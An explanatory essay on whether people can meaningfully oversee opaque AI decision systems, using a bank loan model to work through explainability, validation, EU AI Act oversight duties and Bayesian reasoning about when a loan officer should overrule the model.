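# Human oversight of unexplainable AI: explanation, validation and what can reasonably be demanded

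## What does it mean to explain, validate or oversee a black box?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person monitors what an AI system does and can step in. Explainability means that someone can find out why the system produced a particular output. Many laws and ethical codes require both for systems that help to decide who gets a loan, whether a scan shows a tumour or how long a convicted person stays in prison. Explainability is usually meant to make oversight possible. But many of the most capable systems are neural networks, and it is usually very hard to tell why a neural network gave one output rather than another. People call such systems opaque, or black boxes.

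Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether anyone can properly oversee an opaque system. Some of the disagreement is about words, because "explain" and "oversee" each have several meanings. An example helps distinguish them. Suppose a person applies to a bank for a consumer loan, and the bank runs the application through an opaque model, which outputs a rejection. Under the bank's rules, a rejection takes effect only once a loan officer has approved it. The officer sees the application and the output and must decide whether to approve the rejection. Meanwhile, the applicant asks for an explanation.

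### Why a trained network is opaque

A neural network is a long calculation. In the loan case the inputs are numbers: income, monthly debt payments, years at the current address and so on. Each unit of the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, for example one that turns every negative sum into zero. In symbols, a unit computes

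h = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights, b a constant and f the fixed function. The results become the inputs of the next layer of units, and the last unit gives a score, say 0.38, which stands for the estimated probability that the applicant will repay. If the score falls below the bank's threshold, the output is a rejection. No programmer picks the weights. A training procedure runs through past loans whose outcomes the bank knows, and adjusts all the weights a little at a time in whichever direction makes the errors smaller.

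Anyone who holds the model can print out every weight and every intermediate number. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, argues that this does not help, because there are too many operations for anyone to survey and because they are "sub-symbolic", which means that a single operation has no readable meaning. Even a tiny network has both problems. With 20 inputs, two layers of 100 units and one output, it has 2,000 + 10,000 + 100 = 12,100 weights, and so needs 12,100 multiplications for each application. Large language models have billions of weights. An officer who worked through the tiny network's multiplications might learn that the 57th unit of the second layer multiplied 0.83 by −0.41, but nothing about the applicant corresponds to that operation.

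According to Buijsman, we cannot explain why a black box gave one output rather than another, either for a single input or for its behaviour in general. Because developers do not understand the system's general behaviour well enough to predict its mistakes, they mostly find them through extensive testing. Buijsman cites Tesla's driving software, which classified the full moon as an orange traffic light, causing cars to slow down in the middle of the highway.

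When a program is made of hand-written rules, the reason for each decision is in the code. A bank's programmers might, for example, write a rule that rejects an application if monthly debt payments exceed 40% of monthly income. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, calls this kind of automation inherently explicable, and adds that it is opaque only where an institution does not want people to know how it decides. Such secrecy is a real problem for applicants, but the bank could end it by publishing its rules, whereas a bank that uses an opaque network does not itself know the reason for a rejection.

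The line between the two is a bit less clear than this suggests. No one could survey a rulebook of a hundred thousand lines, though each line would still mean something. Some trained models, which researchers call interpretable, are easy to read. If training produces a scorecard that adds up six weighted factors, an officer can follow it directly. The difficulty therefore comes from size combined with unreadable parts, not from training itself. Developers accept this difficulty because hand-written rules, as Robbins also points out, cover only the situations their designers thought of and may give terrible results in others.

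### How it happened, what counted, and whether it was right

Someone who asks why the model rejected the application could be told that the inputs, multiplied through the weights, gave 0.38, and that the threshold is 0.5. This is a causal account, but an answer of that form fits every rejection the bank has issued. Robbins discusses a 2015 case in which Google's image software labelled two young Black people as gorillas. Google could have replied that features of the image correlated highly with training images under that label. Robbins doubts that this would have satisfied anyone, because people wanted to know which features of that particular image had led to the label.

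Robbins also gives an everyday example. A child who has hit her brother can explain that she raised her right arm and moved it forward at high velocity, or that he took her favourite stuffed animal. The second explanation gives a consideration that counted towards the act, and a parent can judge whether it was a good enough one. The kind of explanation that matters for oversight is likewise an account of the considerations that led the system to a particular output. A network does not deliberate, so its "considerations" have to be something like the features of the application that made the difference, such as a high ratio of debt to income, or a postcode.

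A justification, unlike an explanation, consists of reasons that show an output to be right, whether or not the system used them. Robbins illustrates the difference with a chess player who makes a move because it will make the board look more balanced, and the move happens to be the best one available. The wish for balance explains the move, but the move is justified by the strength of the resulting position, which played no part in the player's choice. Robbins doubts that anyone would or should take this player's advice on a later move. For oversight, this means that one right output reached for a bad reason gives very little reason to trust the next one.

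The same can happen with higher stakes. An algorithm might flag someone as a dangerous criminal because of their race, and the person might in fact be dangerous. Robbins holds that a judge should know that race led to the flag and should reject the algorithm's decision, whether or not it is correct. In the bank example, the officer might read the file, see that debt payments would take up 60% of the applicant's income, and conclude that rejection is right. This gives the officer a justification, but it doesn't rule out that the model's output depended on the applicant's postcode.

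Validating a system means gathering evidence from tests, trials and monitoring about how often its outputs are right, and under which conditions. For instance, a bank can validate its model by checking what share of borrowers with a score of 0.9 repaid, and whether that share is similar among young borrowers or in a recession.

Robbins thinks a good record like that is an unsatisfying justification, and imagines the best heart surgeon in the world leaving a sponge inside a patient. If a nurse asks why, "The best surgeon did it" is no answer. The example is somewhat loaded, because the nurse already knows that sponges do not belong inside patients and so has strong evidence against this particular act. A loan officer with a borderline application has no comparable evidence. In that case the model's record seems to be at least some reason to believe its output, and how strong a reason is one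 of the things in dispute.

### What the officer, the applicant and the auditor need

The loan officer needs an explanation that helps to tell a sound rejection from an unsound one. Suppose the explanation is a debt-to-income ratio of 45%. Robbins observes that the applicant would find this interesting but could not tell whether it justifies a rejection, since that takes knowledge of lending. Similarly, a heat map of the parts of a brain scan that contributed most to a tumour diagnosis might help a physician but would probably be useless to the patient. Robbins concludes that if the purpose is human control over the decision, the explanation should go to the person who uses the system.

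The applicant, by contrast, doesn't need to assess the bank's lending standards, but does want to know whether the bank has its facts right and what would have to change for a later application to succeed. If the 45% includes a car loan that the applicant paid off in March, the applicant may be the only person who knows it. Robbins accepts that people in this position should sometimes get an explanation, to serve ethical goals other than control. Their legal rights under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and Article 86 of its AI Act are also separate from the officer's powers.

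An auditor, who might work for the bank or for a regulator, looks at thousands of applications together to find out how often the model is wrong, for which groups of people, and whether its performance has slipped since the last test. An explanation of one rejection is not much help with that. Robbins mentions an algorithm that classifies moles as malignant or not and performs poorly on patients with dark skin, although it does not use skin colour as a consideration. An explanation of a single output could look sound without revealing this problem, but a comparison of error rates between groups would reveal it.

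Oversight, then, happens at two levels. The officer oversees individual cases by checking the model's outputs before they take effect. The bank's management oversees the system as a whole, using the auditor's findings to decide whether to use the model at all, for which loans and within what limits, and when to stop using it.

Even for oversight of individual cases, some definitions demand more than others. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Johannes Walter of the Leibniz Centre for European Economic Research says that oversight at its most basic means a person can intervene or overrule the algorithm's decision. An officer with a working override button meets that standard. Robbins describes a more demanding one, on which the officer must also have the information needed to accept, disregard, challenge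 or overrule the output for good reason. Whether the button alone counts as oversight is a conceptual question, while experiments can test whether officers who receive explanations catch more bad rejections. What the bank owes the applicant is a moral and legal question, and it might owe an explanation even if explanations had never improved a lending decision.

### Where the demand for explanation comes from

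Robbins lists many organisations that had called for explainable AI by 2019, including Microsoft, Google and the World Economic Forum. The version of this demand that philosophers discuss most under the name "explicability" comes from Luciano Floridi and colleagues' 2018 ethical framework for what they called a good AI society. They argued that AI will promote human autonomy only if people know how it would act in their place when they decide what to delegate to it. They also wanted individuals to have access to a plain and accurate account of how a system reached a socially significant decision, especially when the consequences were unwelcome.

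Those individuals are in the applicant's position. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation, had a different reader in mind in its 2017 principles, which call for any autonomous system involved in a judicial decision to provide an explanation that a competent human authority can audit. Robbins takes the main purpose of all such principles to be "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons, which suggests that the explanation is for the officer. So from early on, explanations were demanded for at least three kinds of recipient, and an argument that defeats the demand for one may not defeat it for the others.

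The demand is now partly law in the European Union. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include the loan model. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a list of worked examples, includes a system that scores a person's creditworthiness to support a decision on consumer credit or a mortgage. The officer's presence does not change this classification. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, under the Commission's draft guidelines human involvement is irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk, but the Act requires it for every system that is.

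The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its deployer, here the bank, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The system must come with instructions that state its accuracy, the measures against which the provider tested and validated it, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. The instructions must also describe the system's capacity to supply information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable", and give figures for particular groups of people "when appropriate". The duty to report overall test results is unqualified, so the Article's requirements are stricter for validation than for explanation.

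Article 14 concerns oversight. As the text stands in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations properly, and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
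- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much;
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in the system's operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure.

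The word "explanation" does not appear in this list. The closest item is the ability to interpret the output correctly, which can be read in two ways. On the weaker reading, an officer interprets the score correctly if they know that 0.38 is an estimated probability of repayment. On the stronger reading, they must also know what about the applicant made the score so low. An opaque model can satisfy the weaker reading without any explanation, and the Article's wording does not settle which reading applies. The Article also does not require a person to confirm each output, except in remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. In the example, the officer signs off on every rejection because the bank's own rules require it.

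The provider's duty is also only to enable the officer to do these things, which does not guarantee that the officer will do them. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises this emphasis on the provider because a system's design and the setting in which people use it also cause over-reliance, and the Act does not deal with those causes adequately.

None of this binds the bank yet. The EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, gives the original starting date for the high-risk rules as 2 August 2026. Days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Articles 13 and 14 now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical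 devices. A system already in service on the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private bank that starts using its model in 2026 and does not significantly change its design might therefore never have to meet Article 14 for that model. The amendments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full, did not change the wording of the two articles.

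### Three objections

Critics object to the demand for explanation on different grounds. One objection is that explanation cannot do what oversight requires of it. Perhaps nobody can extract from an opaque model the considerations that really produced its output, and the officer gets only a plausible story. Or the explanation may be accurate but still not help, as Robbins argues, because only an officer who already knows which considerations are acceptable could use it.

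Another objection is that validation can replace explanation. If tests show the model is right often enough under the conditions in which the bank uses it, the officer has good reason to accept its outputs without knowing how the model produces them. Buijsman traces this view through several writers. Its most explicit form is the "computational reliabilism" of Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, who hold that a reliable process justifies belief in its results. They count expert knowledge of the field as part of reliability, along with test scores.

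The remaining objection is that the demand is excessive because it holds machines to a standard that people do not meet. Buijsman draws it from Alex John London's work on medicine. Doctors have often used effective treatments without knowing why they worked, and people in general are not very good at explaining their own decisions. London argues that if a hospital rejects a more accurate system because it is opaque, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will undergo unnecessary tests.

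## Can a person oversee a system without knowing its reasons?

If the loan officer cannot find out why the model rejected an application, it is tempting to conclude that the officer is not really overseeing anything. In steps, the argument is:

1. To oversee a decision is to be able to accept or overrule it on good grounds.
2. Nobody has good grounds for accepting or overruling a decision without knowing the considerations that led to it.
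3. An opaque system does not disclose the considerations that led to its outputs.
4. Therefore nobody oversees the decisions of an opaque system.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them, and premise 2 is the most plausible one to reject. Premise 3 is nearly true by definition, at least until someone finds a reliable way to extract the considerations. Premise 1 is stricter than Walter's minimal definition, which requires only that a person can intervene. But an officer who decides by tossing a coin meets that definition, and it would be odd to call that oversight.

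How much the argument proves depends on how strictly one reads premise 2. If it is true by definition of "good grounds", then oversight of an opaque system is a contradiction, and no one could comply with a law that requires it. A single conceivable overseer who has good grounds without knowing the system's considerations would refute this reading. If premise 2 is instead a generalisation about real overseers, with the time, training and tools they have, then such oversight is impossible in practice, but better tools might make it possible. If premise 2 is an exaggeration, and overseers without explanations have some grounds but not very good ones, then such oversight exists but is weak. A few successful interventions would not refute this last claim. To test it, one would have to measure how many errors overseers catch and how many correct outputs they wrongly override.

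Buijsman reaches a version of the weakness claim. He argues that good explanations would make an output easier to check, and that effective oversight seems to depend on them. But he accepts that if an opaque system still leads to better results overall, its opacity is no outcome-based reason to prefer a less accurate process.

### The case for needing reasons

Brand, a doctoral researcher in AI ethics at Télécom Paris, defends something like premise 2. Brand argues that an explanation lets a person justify a course of action, that being able to justify it helps to make the person responsible, and that responsibility brings meaningful human control. Brand concludes that explainable AI is "a necessary input to meaningful human control". The argument shows how explanations could contribute to control, but to show that they are necessary, Brand would also have to rule out every other way of justifying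 a decision. The officer who sees from the file that the applicant's debts are too high already seems able to justify the decision without any explanation from the model.

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, have a better argument, because they consider a case in which the applications alone don't determine the right choice. Herbert, a human resources manager, has to fill an important position. From the top ten applications, he picks a top three that includes April, a Black woman, because of her work experience, her grades from Yale, a foreign language and a period of work abroad. The hiring system leaves her out of its top three. Herbert's reasons are good but not conclusive, and a trustworthy watchdog has accredited the system. Perhaps the system is biased against Black women. Or perhaps it has detected that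 people with exactly these qualifications soon leave for better jobs, which would make April's strengths a reason against hiring her. Herbert can't tell which, so he can't weigh the system's reasons against his own. Baum and colleagues conclude that his decision will be arbitrary whatever he chooses.

They turn this into a dilemma. If Herbert and the system agree, or if his own reasons are conclusive, the recommendation is pointless, since he would have made the same decision without it. If he and the system disagree and his reasons are inconclusive, he lacks the knowledge he needs to be morally responsible for the decision.

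Baum and colleagues concede in a footnote that Herbert could sometimes go by track records. They add that the two records may be equally good, and that for a task like finding the best applicant it can be hard to establish a record at all. I think the concession is a large one, or at least larger than a footnote suggests.

It turns premise 2 into a claim about cases where nobody knows the system's accuracy, or where the person and the system are equally accurate.

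The reply does not answer another part of their argument. Suppose Herbert follows a recommendation to reject April that is due to bias. He knows that he is rejecting her, but he is not in a position to know that he is discriminating against her. The decision is wrong because of the consideration behind it, and Herbert can't tell that from April's file, since a rejection for a good reason could look exactly the same. An explanation might list her hobbies and her postcode, and Herbert might then notice that the neighbourhood is mostly Black. The judge in Robbins's example, who should reject a flag based on race even if the flag is correct, also needs an explanation. So premise 2 is more or less right about single decisions that are wrong because of their reasons. But many of the errors that overseers look for, such as a missed tumour, are errors whatever led the system to make them.

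### Grounds that do not depend on the system's reasons

The simplest alternative to knowing a system's reasons is to check its output. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) imagine a security service whose opaque system flags possible threats. The system flags an unarmed person, but a reviewer looks at the video footage, sees no weapon and takes no action against the person. The reviewer may never learn which pattern in the training data led to the mistake, but has excellent grounds for overruling the flag. The example is hypothetical, but one conceivable case is enough to show that overseeing an opaque system is not a contradiction.

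In mathematics, a check can be almost complete. Suppose an AI system proves a conjecture and writes the proof in Lean, a language in which a small program can check every step. To decide whether to accept the result, a mathematician has to confirm that the Lean statement expresses the conjecture and then run the checker. The mathematician doesn't need to know why the system chose its approach, because that doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

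Loans are near the other extreme, because nothing in an application proves that the applicant will repay, and a bank that rejects the application never finds out whether they would have. The officer must rely on less direct grounds, such as a second judgement based only on the file, or the model's error rate in tests. A separate program might also flag an application unlike those in the training data, such as one from someone with a seasonal income in a foreign currency.

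*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of monitoring as signal detection. Overseers gather cues that something may be wrong and intervene once the cues are strong enough. Useful cues include valid confidence estimates, outputs that break the rules of the field, and signs that the conditions of use differ from those of training. Explanations are one of several possible sources of cues.

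A warning that an input is unusual gives the officer a reason to set the output aside, but not to assume the opposite, so the officer should decide the case from scratch. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes conformal prediction, a method that builds this handover into the system. The system outputs a set of answers that has at least a chosen probability, such as 95%, of containing the right one. If the loan model's set contains only "will default", the output stands. If it contains both "will repay" and "will default", the officer decides. The guarantee is an average over cases similar to those the developers used to set up the method, so it gives little assurance about a very unusual applicant.

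*Justifiability and AI* (2026) generalises the point with a distinction from the philosophy of action. Motivating reasons are the considerations on which an agent acted, and normative reasons are those that really count for or against the act. The paper argues that a justification needs only normative reasons, and concludes that people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. This conclusion fits the proof and the video footage well but fits April's case badly, because there Herbert needs to know the motivating reason.

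### When to overrule a system that is usually right

Herbert's predicament, in which his own judgement conflicts with the output of an accredited system, looks less hopeless with some numbers. Suppose a loan decision has two possible answers, the model is right 95% of the time, and the officer, working alone, is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 applications, we should then expect:

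| | Officer right | Officer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 760 | 190 |
| **Model wrong** | 40 | 10 |

Because there are only two possible answers, the officer and the model disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, which happens in 230 cases, or 23%. The model is right in 190 of these, or about 83%. An officer who knows nothing else about a case should therefore never overrule the model. Overruling it at every disagreement would lower accuracy from 95% to 80%.

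So if Herbert knows figures like these, deferring to the system is not arbitrary. The system is also useful when it agrees with him. The officer and the system agree in 770 cases and are right in 760 of them, almost 99%, compared with 80% for the officer alone. A bank could use whether they agree to decide which applications deserve more of the officer's time.

The result is awkward for oversight of individual cases all the same. If the officer should always defer, the officer's approval adds nothing to the accuracy of the decisions. The officer could add something by picking out the 40 cases in which the model is wrong and the officer right, but that takes further evidence. Call the evidence E. At a disagreement, the odds that the model is right are 190 to 40, or 4.75 to 1. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after seeing E are

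4.75 × P(E | model right) / P(E | model wrong),

where both probabilities refer to cases of disagreement. If the two kinds of mistake cost the same, overruling pays only when these odds fall below 1, which means that E must be more than 4.75 times as likely if the model is wrong as if it is right.

For example, suppose the officer phones the applicant's employer whenever there is a disagreement, and overrules the model if the call reveals an error in the income figure. Suppose also that calls reveal such an error in 50% of the disagreements in which the model is wrong and 5% of those in which it is right, a ratio of 10. The officer then corrects 20 wrong outputs and spoils 9 or 10 right ones, and accuracy rises to about 96%. Now suppose the officer instead overrules the model because of a vague unease, felt in 50% of the disagreements in which the model is wrong and 25% of those in which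 it is right, a ratio of only 2. The officer still corrects 20 wrong outputs but spoils 47 or 48 right ones, and accuracy falls to about 92%.

Strong evidence can come from information that the model lacks, such as a letter confirming that the applicant has paid off a car loan. To recognise such information, the officer has to know what went into the model, but Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) of the AI Act mentions understanding a system's output and never its input. The officer's own judgement can also be strong enough evidence. The 80% is an average, and the officer may be right 99% of the time on some files, such as those where an applicant has obviously entered a monthly income as a yearly one. If the model is no more accurate than usual on such files, the officer should overrule it.

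The model's score helps too. If the score is well calibrated, 38 out of 100 applicants with a score of 0.38 would repay, so the odds of repayment are 0.38/0.62, or about 0.61. If an officer who is right 80% of the time independently judges that the applicant will repay, that judgement multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4. This raises them to 2.45, a probability of 71%, and the officer should overrule the rejection. With a score of 0.05, the same judgement raises the probability to only 17%, and the rejection should stand. The factor of 4 is probably too high for borderline applications, which the officer is also likely to find hard.

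It also matters which outputs the officer reviews. In the bank example the officer sees only rejections, so the model's overall accuracy is the wrong figure to give them. Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 applicants would repay, and that the model is right about 95% of them and about 95% of the 100 who would default. It then rejects 45 good applicants and 95 bad ones. An officer who is right 80% of the time in both groups would approve 36 of those 45 and 19 of those 95. So when the officer would approve an applicant the model rejected, the officer is right in 36 out of 55 cases, or 65%, and should overrule the model. The model is still more accurate overall, because when it approves an applicant whom the officer would reject, it is right in 171 out of 175 cases.

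This evidence doesn't explain the model's output, but an explanation could work in the same way. Suppose the officer learns that the applicant's postcode was decisive. With the original figures, this justifies overruling the model only if postcode is decisive more than 4.75 times as often in wrong outputs as in right ones. An explanation that looks equally sensible whether the output is right or wrong has a ratio of 1 and should not change the officer's mind. Experiments are needed to establish whether explanations help real overseers.

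It is optimistic to assume that the officer and the model make independent errors. They read the same file, so a forged payslip may mislead both. The officer may also see the model's score first, and Sterz and colleagues describe how a high risk score can anchor a judge, who then notices mainly the information that fits it. Suppose the officer and the model are both wrong in 30 cases out of 1,000 instead of 10, while their individual accuracies stay the same. They now disagree in 190 cases, and the model is right in 170 of them, so the officer needs evidence with a ratio above 8.5. When they agree, about 4% of the outputs are wrong, up from 1.3%. In the worst case, the officer is wrong whenever the model is, and so cannot correct any of its errors.

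Sterz and colleagues mention the option of showing the officer the output only after the officer has reached a judgement. Doing so should reduce the part of the correlation that comes from anchoring, but it would not help with the forged payslip.

### What an effective overseer has to know

The possibility of good grounds does not guarantee that an actual overseer has them, or can act on them. Sterz and colleagues start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly the reduction of risk, and hold that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions are met:

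- **Causal power:** the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button does not count, nor does an override that the organisation ignores.
- **Epistemic access:** the overseer has sufficient knowledge of the situation, including the risks, the available interventions and their likely effects.
- **Self-control:** the overseer can decide on a course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion can undermine this, and so can a job so dull that nobody could keep paying attention.
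- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce the risks. A racist who oversees university admissions and overrides high rankings of people of colour fails this condition, even with the other three in place.

Epistemic access is the condition closest to premise 2. Sterz and colleagues say it need not be perfect and mention explainability as one measure that could improve it. They leave "sufficient" vague because how much knowledge is enough depends on the context. So on their account, an overseer needs the system's reasons only where nothing else would provide enough knowledge to reduce the risk.

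They also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility. This brings their account close to the argument about Herbert and April, and Kevin Baum co-wrote both papers. But in the earlier paper, Herbert is responsible only if he is in a position to know his action under the relevant descriptions, including "discriminating against April". A manager could know enough to reduce the number of bad hiring decisions without knowing that a particular decision discriminates against someone. So a person can be good at reducing risk overall without being responsible for a particular act of discrimination.

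Opacity can also weaken an overseer's intention to intervene. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who have to file a report after each override may hold back if they doubt they could explain it well. An officer in this position has to give reasons for departing from an output that came with none, so it is easier to approve the rejection.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), by the research organisation Data & Society, covers AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. It gives a similar list: knowledge of the system's capabilities and limitations, observation of its actions, control of its behaviour, and timely intervention. Data & Society warns that companies often treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources to supervise. Users then become "liability sponges", who absorb the blame for failures that began elsewhere. An explanation would not fix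 this if users still had no power to act on it.

### Meaningful human control

A person kept "in the loop" of an autonomous weapon as a safeguard can do little if the weapon acts faster than anyone can react, so people in the debate over such weapons have demanded that human control be "meaningful". Davidovic, in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, argues that people who call for such control often fail to say what it is for, and that its purpose has to be clear before anyone can decide how to achieve it. The purpose matters for premise 2 because video footage may be enough to prevent mistaken attacks, but may not be enough to make someone responsible for the reasons behind an attack.

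Control in the ordinary sense does not require knowing a system's reasons. *What does "Meaningful Human Control" mean?* cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's definition: A controls B if A can put B into whichever of its normal states A wants. Most drivers control their cars in this sense without understanding the engine. The page also cites Deane Baker's point that one has to know how to exert control, which for a car means knowing what the pedals do. Users of an opaque system may have only part of this knowledge, because they cannot always predict how the system will respond to a new input.

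The best-known philosophical account of meaningful human control is by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski 2025) explains that they adapted it in 2018 from a theory of moral responsibility, and that it has two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Tracing requires at least one person who understands the system's capabilities and appreciates their own moral responsibility for its behaviour.

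Tracing does not specify how much this person must understand. Kozlovski asks whether it is enough to know how the system typically behaves or whether one needs expert knowledge of its inner logic, and says the framework is deliberately vague here so that it can fit different settings. People can learn how an opaque system typically behaves, at least in part. But tracing requires more than naming someone as responsible. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, pointing to the safety driver would have satisfied tracing only if the driver had suitable training and a real chance to act.

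Tracking looks more like premise 2, because someone has to verify that the system responds to the right reasons. However, "system" here includes the people and institutions around the software. If the loan model ignores that an applicant missed payments during an illness, but the officer considers it, the bank's procedure as a whole may still respond to that reason. Testers can also change one detail of an application and see whether the output changes. They can then learn something about what the model responds to without knowing how it works. Baum and colleagues, who favour explanations, note that Santoni de Sio's group proposes to meet both conditions with strategies that don't rely on explainability.

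Kozlovski worries instead that the relevant reasons may not single out one best decision. Suppose one job applicant has more experience and another has more original ideas, and neither is better overall. Herbert could know every consideration behind the system's choice and still have no reason to prefer it to the alternative. So knowing the reasons does not always give an overseer good grounds for overruling a decision.

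### Overseeing cases and overseeing systems

Premise 2 is about individual decisions, but much oversight concerns policies. When the bank's management decides whether to use the model for loans under €20,000, it is accepting or overruling a policy. The considerations behind the policy are known, because people at the bank came up with them. Management needs the auditor's findings about the model's errors. An opaque model can make those errors harder to find, but premise 2 gives no reason to think that management cannot have good grounds for its decision.

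Gaube and colleagues include both levels in their framework, which separates three kinds of oversight. Real-time oversight corrects or stops individual outputs, systemic oversight looks at patterns and may lead to retraining or redesign, and compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. They developed the framework at a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that the seminar's participants adopted the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues.

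One example is a tool that looks for acute bleeding in CT scans of the head. A radiologist who disagrees with the tool's result can change that patient's report. A clinical safety officer monitors the tool for drift, a committee can limit it to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it. The radiologist has to know something about the individual scan, while the others need aggregate data. But some of that data comes from errors that radiologists report, so systemic oversight may suffer if nobody looks carefully at individual cases.

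Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three increasingly demanding aims, which require different knowledge. The first is a handover, in which a person takes over when the system reaches its limits. For this, the loan officer could rely on a warning about unusual applications. The second is detecting errors, for which the officer needs evidence about the particular output. The third is for the person and the system to do better together than either would alone. With the figures used earlier, an officer who knows only the averages cannot achieve this and needs evidence that passes the 4.75 threshold.

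Checking every case can also be a poor use of an overseer's time. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held four workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades. The workshops were small and mostly collected people's experiences, so they do not show which approach catches the most errors. Participants also asked for insight into how the AI reached its decisions and for information about what it could and could not do.

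Opacity also causes problems at the system level. Wood and Rebera consider the threat-detection system as part of an autonomous weapon that operates out of radio contact. No reviewer could look at the footage before an attack, so the people deploying the weapon would have to prevent mistakes by limiting in advance where and when it may operate. But because the system is opaque, they may not know which mistakes it could make, and so may not know which limits to set.

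In some settings, no one could review the output in time, even with a perfect explanation. Baum and colleagues accept that a fully automated car may be permissible if it is clearly safer than human drivers and critical situations leave too little time for a handover. They do not accept the same argument for lethal autonomous weapons, because they think the stakes are too high for no person to be directly responsible.

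## Is an explanation useful only to someone who already knows the right reasons?

Suppose the bank finds a tool that reports exactly which considerations led the model to reject each application. The loan officer would still have to judge whether those considerations were good ones. Robbins thinks this makes the tool pointless, because an officer who knows what counts as a good reason could write those reasons into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning. This is the last of three arguments in his 2019 paper against a general principle that AI must be explicable. The other two are about which decisions need an explanation.

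### Which decisions need an explanation

Robbins expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but he doesn't mind if she can't say why she suddenly started dancing. Only some of the things children do call for an explanation, so it would be odd to demand that children in general be explainable. Robbins argues that the same goes for AI. In his view, a decision needs an explanation if it can cause harm, including violations of rights, no matter who or what makes it. The rejected applicant is therefore owed a reason whether the decision came from an officer, a rulebook or a neural network.

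Many published principles apply only to decisions that significantly affect someone. Robbins replies that once those decisions are specified, the principle no longer has anything to do with AI. This seems right, but it does very little to weaken the defenders' position. They can accept that all harmful decisions need explaining and add that opaque systems deserve special attention because they are especially likely to leave people without an explanation.

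Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, defends a duty of roughly this kind. It covers only morally significant uses of machine learning, and it is "prima facie", meaning that a weightier consideration, such as accuracy in a diagnosis or speed in an emergency, can override it. Medical ethicists have a related dispute about whether explicability belongs beside their four traditional principles of beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. The objection is that explicability seems only to serve those four. Adams (2023), in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, answers that the four also occupy a middle position, between the most general moral norms and the needs of medicine.

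Robbins's second argument is that an unqualified principle would rule out useful, low-risk systems. Banks, for example, use machine learning to spot fraudulent card payments. A false alarm locks the card until the customer confirms the payment. This is annoying, but Robbins sees no reason to demand an explanation for it.

Robbins's most striking example is a program that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to voice patterns associated with cardiac arrest. He gives its accuracy as 93%, compared with 73% for human operators, and says it is 30 seconds faster on average. He argues that it cannot cause harm, because at worst it misses an arrest that the operator would have missed anyway. But in a footnote he raises a worry, which he credits to the philosopher Seumas Miller, that operators might come to assume there is no arrest unless the program detects one, and so miss arrests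 they could have recognised on their own.

We can roughly estimate the effect by treating the two percentages as shares of arrests recognised, and assuming that the program and the operators make independent mistakes and that operators come to rely on the program completely. Out of 100 arrests, the program finds about 25 that the operators would have missed, and misses about 5 that they would have found. The total rises from 73 to 93, but about 5 people are worse off than without the program. If operators instead kept listening for themselves and acted on either their own judgement or the program's alert, they would recognise about 98.

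So the program can cause harm. False alarms, which Robbins's worst case leaves out, could add to it by sending an ambulance to the wrong place. But explaining the program's alerts would not prevent the harm in the footnote, which comes from calls that trigger no alert. Although the program isn't harmless, the example therefore supports Robbins's conclusion that the lack of an explanation should not keep it out of use. He also concedes that establishing that an algorithm carries no risk would be incredibly difficult.

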